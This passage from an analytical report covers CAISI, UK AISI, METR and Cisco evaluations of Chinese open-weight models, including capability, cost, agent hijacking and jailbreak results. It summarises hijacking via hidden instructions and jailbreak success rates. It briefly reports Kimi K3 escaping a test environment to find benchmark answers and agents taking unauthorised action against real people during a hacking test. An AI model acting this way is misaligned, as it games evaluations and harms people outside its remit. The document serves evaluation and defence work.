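| V3.1 | August 21, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 40 |
| V4 Pro | April 24, 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 7 |

The R1 results came more than eight months after the model's release, too late for anyone who had already built a product on it and did not want to replace it. Even V3.1 was no longer DeepSeek's newest model when the report came out, because the company had released an experimental successor the day before. CAISI reported on V4 Pro much sooner after its release, but covered far less.

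### The September 2025 evaluation

CAISI had to evaluate frontier models from China under President Trump's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and others were private benchmarks that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

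*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek therefore couldn't watch the tests or change the model during them. But the results don't reflect any filters DeepSeek adds to its own app.

The table gives some of the capability scores, as the percentage of tasks solved, from a list CAISI published that December.

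| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 26.7 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

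The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in hacking and software engineering. But V3.1 did better than Opus 4 in mathematics and slightly better in science. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight tests in the December list, and lost on the two hacking tests. V3.1 solved more than twice as many of the hacking exercises and software repairs as R1, which DeepSeek had released seven months earlier.

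DeepSeek's low prices were misleading. GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35 percent less on average. Ticong explains that the comparison covered the full cost of finishing a task, including retries and tool use.

DeepSeek's models did much worse on security. In agent hijacking, an AI agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on US frontier models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole their users' login details.

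CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. In one set of questions, V3.1 aligned with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models, according to Ticong. CAISI ran the weights itself, so this behaviour comes from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's servers. A company that builds on the weights will inherit the behaviour unless the company removes it with further training.

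Meanwhile, people were adopting DeepSeek's models quickly, with downloads up nearly 1,000 percent since January. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in four weeks, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model gpt-oss received in its first month. However, CAISI's December figures imply that people downloaded gpt-oss from Hugging Face more than twice as often as R1 in each model's first month.

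### V4 Pro

For the second evaluation, CAISI (2026) ran V4 Pro on cloud servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own test scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI judged that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated but was about eight months behind the frontier.

The gap looked much smaller in DeepSeek's technical report, where V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

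| Test (percent solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
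| Pooled score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro did nearly as well as the best American models on well-known public tests of science and mathematics, and beat Opus 4.6 on some of them. It fell far behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions it used, so developers would find it hard to train for either. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the tasks.

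CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its finding on cost the previous year. Across the seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI used the developers' list prices, so a company that runs the weights on its own hardware could get a very different result.

CAISI reported no results for hijacking, refusals, censorship or adoption this time. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to assess major models' security risks, including jailbreaks and hijacking, within 72 hours of release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), which introduces a Chinese translation of the think tank's report. CAISI took a week to publish results for capability and cost alone, so it would probably need many more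 tests ready in advance to meet that deadline.

### How CAISI pools the scores

The pooled scores come from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, so students can be compared fairly even if one took a harder exam. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as questions.

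It uses the simplest version, in which a model with ability θ attempts a task of difficulty δ and succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Tasks that only strong models solve get a high difficulty, and models that solve many such tasks get a high ability. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

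The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, which here works out as e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points mean tenfold odds:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

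10^(460 / 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On any given task, GPT-5.5's estimated odds of success are about 14 times V4 Pro's. This ratio compares odds, not the number of tasks solved. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance at a task, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance. If V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance, its odds are 1 to 9, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 9, or about a 61 percent chance.

CAISI gives each of these two scores a 28-point margin of error. If the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between about 11 and 18.

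The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything, which simplifies V4 Pro's results considerably. On the hacking test, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and V4 Pro 32 percent, an odds ratio of only about 5. On software repairs the ratio is about 1.5. Some shrinkage in these ratios is normal, because every benchmark includes tasks that both models do easily and tasks that neither can do. But for a reader who cares about one kind of task, the score for that kind of task is more useful than the pooled one.

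### From points to months

CAISI plots models by release date and pooled score, then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses the same method, defines a frontier model as one that scores higher than every earlier model from its country.

The lag is the horizontal distance on this chart. Starting from V4 Pro's score of 800, one moves back in time until reaching the American line, and counts the months. In numbers:

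lag = (height of the US line on the release date − the model's score) / points the US line gains each month

Suppose the American line stands at 1200 when V4 Pro comes out and rises by 50 points a month. If V4 Pro scores 800, it is 400 points below the line, so the lag is 400 / 50 = 8 months. These are round figures for illustration, but a simpler check gives a similar lag, since CAISI found that V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

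If the line rose by 80 points a month instead, the same 400-point gap would be a lag of only 5 months. So the lag can shrink because American models are improving faster, even if the difference in ability stays the same.

CAISI's chart also includes only publicly released models. Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview earlier in April without a general release, so V4 Pro was probably more than eight months behind the best existing model.

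CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" by about eight months, which suggests a fairly steady gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took the result to mean that Chinese models were losing ground, but a single measurement of the lag can't show whether it is growing.

### What the government did with the findings

When the first report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST announced no restrictions on DeepSeek's models with that report, and the second report contains none. CAISI's findings were advice that developers and agencies could follow or ignore.

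Senator Budd (2026) cited both evaluations in the June letter about the reported order to stop publishing, and argued that CAISI's research on DeepSeek's security flaws helps American businesses avoid unsafe models.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Among other things, they recommend finding out which models American organisations are running. That is difficult because a company can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into a product without disclosing where it came from. A bank, for example, can act on CAISI's warning about hijacking only if it knows that its customer-service software contains DeepSeek.

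By then CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader, and its annual budget of $10 million was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the government might soften or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others hoped the closer connection would bring more money and attention.

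Anyone with the weights can also try to fix the problems. Ticong reports, for example, that Huawei and Zhejiang University made a version called DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats. People who keep using the original model don't get this protection.

### Was the comparison fair?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the 2025 report a political "hit piece". Hartford makes "uncensored" versions of open-weight models and so has a stake in the argument, but some of the criticisms are good.

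Hartford objected that CAISI had left out other open-weight models, such as Llama and Mistral's, which might have shown that weak safeguards are common to open models rather than specific to DeepSeek. CAISI did include gpt-oss, and DeepSeek compared quite favourably with it on capability. But NIST's announcement gives no separate security figures for gpt-oss, which Hartford considers very easy to jailbreak. Readers of the announcement therefore can't tell how much of the gap between 94 and 8 percent reflects a difference between Chinese and American models, and how much reflects a difference between open and closed ones.

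CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without added filters, while GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models that their developers can protect, so the jailbreak test partly compared a bare model with protected products. CAISI later explained in its GLM-5.2 assessment that it tests open-weight models without extra safeguards because that is how people who run the weights themselves would get them. It acknowledged that tests of the developers' own services might give different results, especially on security.

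That is a reasonable answer for a company choosing between a downloaded model and a hosted one. It is less relevant to misuse, because a malicious user with the weights can remove the refusals from either DeepSeek's models or gpt-oss. The hijacking results are less affected by this because, as with Muse Spark Open, they concern honest users, who have no reason to weaken the model.

Hartford also objected to private benchmarks, since outsiders can't reproduce the results. The V4 Pro evaluation shows why CAISI uses them anyway. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared six months closer to the frontier than it did on CAISI's. CAISI said it had committed to its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which V4 Pro looked worst. Outsiders have to trust CAISI's PortBench result, but CAISI has made its hacking benchmark public, so they can check that part of the gap themselves.

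On privacy, Hartford accused NIST of conflating DeepSeek's app, which sends users' prompts to servers in China, with the downloaded weights, which don't send data. Hartford is right that tests of the weights can't show what data the app collects. NIST's report also contained no evidence of backdoors, though ordinary benchmarks would be unlikely to find one.

The hardest criticism to answer is that politics may have shaped the evaluations. Lutnick's statement described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", and CAISI tested for Chinese government narratives but not for American ones. CAISI was more careful than Lutnick. MeriTalk noted that it called the results preliminary, said its measurements had known limitations, and denied that including a model implied endorsement or general superiority. The V4 Pro report, which has no statement from Lutnick, also rates DeepSeek as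 the better value for money. This is some evidence that the testers weren't simply producing the results their department wanted.

### Can the lag predict what open models will do?

If open-weight models reliably matched closed ones eight months later, CAISI's early tests of closed models would give the government months of warning about what open-weight models would be able to do. For instance, open-weight models would match the closed models of April 2026 around December.

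The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at building complete exploits on its own, five months after Anthropic's preview. The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity.

A lag measured on hacking alone would have given a better forecast, though one success doesn't show that the method is reliable. UK AISI found that on hacking tasks V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

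Other estimates of the American lead vary widely. An earlier House select committee report on DeepSeek put it at about three months, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The Center for a New American Security estimated 3 to 12 months. Mozilla estimated a four-month lead over China's open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Much of the disagreement probably comes from different tests and dates.

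The House committees argue that much of China's progress comes from distillation, which here means training on American models' answers. If American companies get better at preventing this, Chinese developers may fall further behind. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation.

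A developer that catches up might not publish its model. The committees note reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The lag also can't be used to predict hijacking or censorship, because these depend more on how a developer trains a model than on how capable the model is.

A government can still plan with a range. If it tests a closed model in April and expects an open-weight equivalent 3 to 12 months later, defenders should aim to be ready by July, the start of that range, because patching software too early does much less harm than patching it too late.

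Attackers can do damage with older models in the meantime. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

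## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: one tested after its weights were published, one before

In July 2026, CAISI published findings on two Chinese open-weight models within six days of each other. It downloaded the weights of the first, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and tested the model on its own servers. Moonshot AI had not yet published the weights of the second, Kimi K3, so CAISI and UK AISI tested a hosted version. Their results came out before the public could download the model.

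### GLM-5.2: a month after the weights

Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul safety pledge in 2024 under its old name, Zhipu AI, published GLM-5.2's weights on June 16. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, dates the model's launch to June 13, so any hosted-only period lasted about three days. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17, 31 days after the weights were published. Its main finding was that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, but this was already becoming less relevant because Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 on July 16.

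As with DeepSeek, CAISI avoided the developer's own service. It ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that stores each parameter in one byte instead of two, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that nothing had gone wrong. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it, so a tester who did not know about the prompt would have underrated the model.

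On the pooled scale CAISI had used for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 scored about the same overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The table compares some of GLM-5.2's scores with those of stronger American models.

| Test (percent) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
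| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

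GLM-5.2's results resemble V4 Pro's. It nearly matched the American models on well-known science and mathematics tests but fell far behind on hacking and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI's report also helped to qualify some early publicity. Sivesind wrote that within days of GLM-5.2's launch, the security company Semgrep and The Wall Street Journal had put it in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos at detecting software flaws. A month after the launch, CAISI reported ExploitBench scores of 21.4 for GLM-5.2 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench measures the next stage, turning a flaw into a working attack, so the two results can both be true, and a defender would want to know both.

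UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 separately that July with its own tasks and also found it comparable to Opus 4.6 on individual hacking tasks, which makes the four-month figure more convincing, at least for shorter tasks. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5. UK AISI estimated that a full run of this attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Opus model, so an attacker could afford nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2 on the same budget.

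### Refusals that depended on the wording

Z.ai had published no results on hacking, hijacking or refusals for CAISI to check. CAISI's own results in these areas were mixed.

GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking quite well. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none made the model carry out the attacker's instructions. GLM-5.2 also resisted an automated system that kept devising new attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. A company choosing a model to read its email would find these results useful, especially after CAISI's warnings about DeepSeek.

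GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI wrote, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which call for a working attack without mentioning any criminal aim. Attackers have no reason to announce what they are planning, so the ExploitBench result is probably the better guide to the help they would get.

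GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether it was correct, so this result doesn't show how useful the answers would be.

Having the weights and three weeks let CAISI test more widely and in private, but it did not use them to estimate the worst case. It noted that users can strip out a model's refusals but did not test a version without them, and it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference for hacking, since GLM-5.2 had not refused the practical tasks, but it could matter a lot for biology. The assessment contains no worst-case fine-tuning of the kind OpenAI did on gpt-oss, and no test of how far the model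 could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Kimi K3: a week on a hosted service

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its apps and API on July 16. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised to release the full weights by July 27. It was already preparing for the release with inference partners, companies that run models for their own customers. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown.

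CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, after its release. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, a week after the hosted release and four days before the weights were due. Neither institute has described any arrangement with Moonshot.

The institutes measured hacking ability in two ways. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser and awards partial credit for how much of an attack it builds. The other test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average score for the leading American models, which the institutes did not name, comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

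| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 percent | 24 percent | 76 percent on average |
| Tasks reaching full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | None reported | 6 and 7 in 10 for the most capable |

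Full code execution means that an attacker can run any program on the target machine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* noted that neither Chinese model managed this on any task. K3's 32 percent therefore reflects only partial progress, not the share of attacks it completed.

The one complete attack on the simulated network is harder to interpret. If K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts and finished all 32 steps in one of them, it reached about step 15 on average in the other nine:

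(10 × 17 − 32) / 9 ≈ 15.3

So it usually stalled around halfway. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or about 65 percent. The 10 percent is itself very uncertain, because a single success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

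UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network in the test had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure a route through it existed. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the staff and spoil the next one.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That is a poor result for Moonshot, but it made the test more informative because refusals and filters seem to have hidden very little of the weights' capabilities, at least in hacking.

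### What the hosted version ruled out

The institutes ran only a selection of their tests. They attributed this to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" but did not say what these were. Usage limits are one possible reason. Each attempt at the network attack could use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts could use a billion, a large amount for a service that had just opened.

CAISI may also have wanted to keep its test questions secret. If it sends them to a developer's service, the developer can keep them and train the next model on them. A private benchmark like PortBench would lose much of its value after one such test.

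Because the institutes could run so few tests, they estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. For every other model, they pooled results from more tasks, covering more kinds of hacking. A ranking based on one benchmark can easily be wrong. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but lost to it by 5 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Scores on the same benchmark also varied slightly that month, with GLM-5.2 scoring 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint one. K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than that difference, and K3 also got further through the simulated network, which supports the ranking.

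The institutes did not have K3's weights, so they could not remove its refusals, train it to be better at hacking or examine its internal workings. They also published nothing on biological weapons, hijacking or whether K3 behaved differently when it recognised a test. Given enough time, testers could study at least some of these topics through a hosted service, without the weights.

The evaluators who tested K3 before its weights were published also could not be sure that they were testing the model Moonshot would publish. A developer can change a model between its hosted release and the publication of its weights, as Mistral did when it trained Large 4 for three more weeks. There is no public sign that Moonshot changed K3, but how a model is hosted can also affect its results. Anzen Research, a little-known auditor, tested K3 on Moonshot's filtered service and tested the official weights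 running elsewhere, and got materially different results. However, it had K3's reasoning switched on for the filtered service and off for the official weights, so the filter may not have caused the difference.

### No fuller assessment after July 27

Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as promised, along with a technical report (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The company does not appear to have responded publicly to the joint assessment, and there is no sign that the findings led it to change the model or the release date.

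Once the weights were out, the institutes no longer needed Moonshot's service. UK AISI had said earlier in July that it intended to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 as soon as the weights were released. By mid-November, the list of publications on its website included no such test. The institutes updated the joint assessment on August 12, more than two weeks after the release, but still called it preliminary and described the weights as forthcoming.

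Either institute may have tested the weights and kept the results confidential. CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November. UK AISI had disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. It was still making its test environment more secure in October, which may have delayed other work.

The July ranking of K3, based on a week of limited testing, has proved about right so far. The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own systems. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete one of the company's multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had completed none, and the best closed models were still clearly ahead of both.

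The institutes had measured what K3 could do when told to attack a network, but not whether it would break rules without being told to. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then, people all over the world had copies of the model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: safer training data, no published government test

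Moonshot used a similar schedule for its next major model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model became available as a hosted service on October 23, and the company promised the weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were on Hugging Face.

This time Moonshot had tried to limit the model's hacking ability before anyone outside the company could use it. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed that this ability rose steadily with more training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach hacking. It traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

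Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using an in-house test in which models attack real, recently disclosed software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test (percent) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5 |

Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the model still scored 47.7 points higher than K3, compared with 57.2 points higher before the removal, so only about a sixth of the improvement was lost. Maier credits Moonshot with publishing a rare before-and-after comparison, but thinks the effect was more modest than the company implies.

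People with the weights may also be able to restore some of the hacking ability. Security material is easy to find, and Moonshot's cuts don't stop them from fine-tuning the model on it. UK AISI reported in October that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked well, but that the effects did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. Protein modelling is very different from hacking, so this finding is only a reason to test whether fine-tuning restores the ability in K3.1 Pro.

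The new model also shows that testing one version can reveal little about what its weights could do after more training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training. In about three months, Moonshot turned a model that solved a third of these tasks into one that could solve nine tenths. Few attackers could afford that much training, but a well-funded state might, and K3's weights had been available since July.

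Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months, and that open models help more organisations check their own software. The comparison with closed models is a weak defence on its own, because their developers can block misuse and ban customers. DeepSeek's score is more relevant, because if V4.1-Flash was already better at hacking and free to download, K3.1 Pro added little for attackers.

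An independent test during the hosted-only period casts some doubt on this. Within two days of the launch, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. K3.1 Pro scored 64 percent on the company's index of hacking ability, compared with 41 for K3 and 57 for a version of V4.1-Flash. On one of the company's individual security tests, the score rose from 58 to 95. Moonshot and Artificial Analysis used different tasks and perhaps different versions of DeepSeek's model, so neither ranking is conclusive. Whether Moonshot's claim about marginal risk holds depends on which test one trusts, and a government institute could have helped resolve the disagreement before November 4.

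No institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro in those 12 days. UK AISI's list had nothing on it by mid-November, and CAISI does not appear to have published an evaluation. They could have tested it privately, but the public evidence before the weights came out consisted of Moonshot's own figures and a commercial benchmark.

### Can a hosted-only period replace early access?

A narrow assessment before release can be enough for some purposes. The joint assessment of K3 established before the release whether Moonshot was about to give everyone a model as good at hacking as the best closed ones, which was an urgent question. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was much broader but came a month after that model's release. The institutes also did not need a signed agreement with Moonshot to test K3, which matters because no Chinese developer has a testing agreement with either government.

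However, K3 was hosted-only for only 7 working days and K3.1 Pro for 8, compared with the 20 in the EU's code of practice and the 17 that Mistral allowed for Large 4. Institutes with automated tests ready on launch day could get more done in that time, but it is still too short to investigate a surprising result or build a new test.

If the K3 results had been alarming, four days would have been enough to tell government departments not to use the model and to warn banks and hospitals, but most banks and hospitals could not have acted on the warning in that time. A hospital that takes a month to install security updates gains very little from learning about a tool four days before attackers have it.

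Only Moonshot could have delayed the weights. Its published date was not binding, and Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 that August, though on its own judgement. Moonshot would have had to disappoint its partners and everyone watching the countdown on the advice of two foreign governments. Constantin notes that one of them had accused Moonshot that same month of using banned Nvidia chips, so the company might reasonably have wondered whether the advice was really about safety.

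Changing the model in that time would have been harder still. New filters on Moonshot's own service would not have applied to downloaded copies. Removing hacking material from the training data, as the company later did for K3.1 Pro, would have meant retraining the model and abandoning the planned release date.

Evaluators can get a reasonable sense of how capable a model is while it is available only through a hosted service, before a set date for publishing its weights. But this is a poor substitute for early access when the results might be a reason not to publish. Developers could make the hosted period more useful without handing over the weights. They could let evaluators use a version that doesn't refuse requests, allow fine-tuning through the service, agree not to keep the test questions, and confirm afterwards that the published weights are the ones evaluators tested.

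They could also stop announcing the date in advance. Moonshot could have promised to release K3's weights once outside testers had finished, or after 20 working days if none came forward. Its users would have waited two and a half weeks longer, until mid-August. That delay is a real disadvantage for a company competing with free models, and it would hardly be worthwhile for a model much less capable than those people can already download. But it seems modest for K3, which was about to become the strongest open-weight hacking model that either institute had tested.

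## Independent evaluators working from published weights

Once Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, anyone with enough computing power could add to the testing by UK AISI and CAISI, which had covered only hacking. Two weeks after the weights came out, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on a much wider range of topics, including honesty, persuasion, resistance to jailbreaks and dangerous knowledge. Agarwal worked alone, posted the logs online and did not need Moonshot's permission.

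Supporters of open weights sometimes argue that early access matters little, because so many people will test a model once they can download it. Studies by METR, Cisco and the non-profit research group FAR.AI give some evidence on whether that is true.

### METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen

METR measures how well AI models do software tasks on their own. It hires experts to attempt each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon.

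METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) came out 48 days after the model, and its *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) came out 44 days after R1. The tasks for R1 included hacking, AI research and skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. R1 had a time horizon of 35 minutes, slightly longer than that of OpenAI's o1-preview from the previous September. On a separate set of AI research problems, with 16 hours for each, it did about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile. METR found no significant evidence that R1 was more dangerous on its own than existing models.

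METR cautioned that more work on the software around R1 might have raised its scores further, since less than a week of adjustments had noticeably improved them on practice tasks. METR also did not check whether the model was deliberately underperforming.

In June 2025 METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models, after running each eight times on 131 tasks. DeepSeek's R1-0528, then a month old, had a time horizon of 31 minutes, compared with 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The oldest of the six, Qwen2-72B, had been public for more than a year and had a time horizon of about 2 minutes. METR had spent only about one working day adapting its setup to each model.

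This time METR used a different set of tasks, and R1 scored 27 minutes instead of 35. The uncertainty range for the new figure was 14 to 51 minutes, which includes both results but makes it hard to rank models with similar scores.

### Cisco's comparison of eight open-weight models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues at Cisco, which sells security products, tested how easily attackers could get eight models to break their own rules. They sent each model 1,024 single requests, then tried longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and a ratio calculated from Cisco's figures.

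| Model | Single request (percent) | Conversation (percent) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0 | 92.8 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7 | 87.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7 | 86.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1 | 79.7 | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4 | 54.2 | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4 | 48.4 | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4 | 39.7 | 6.2 |
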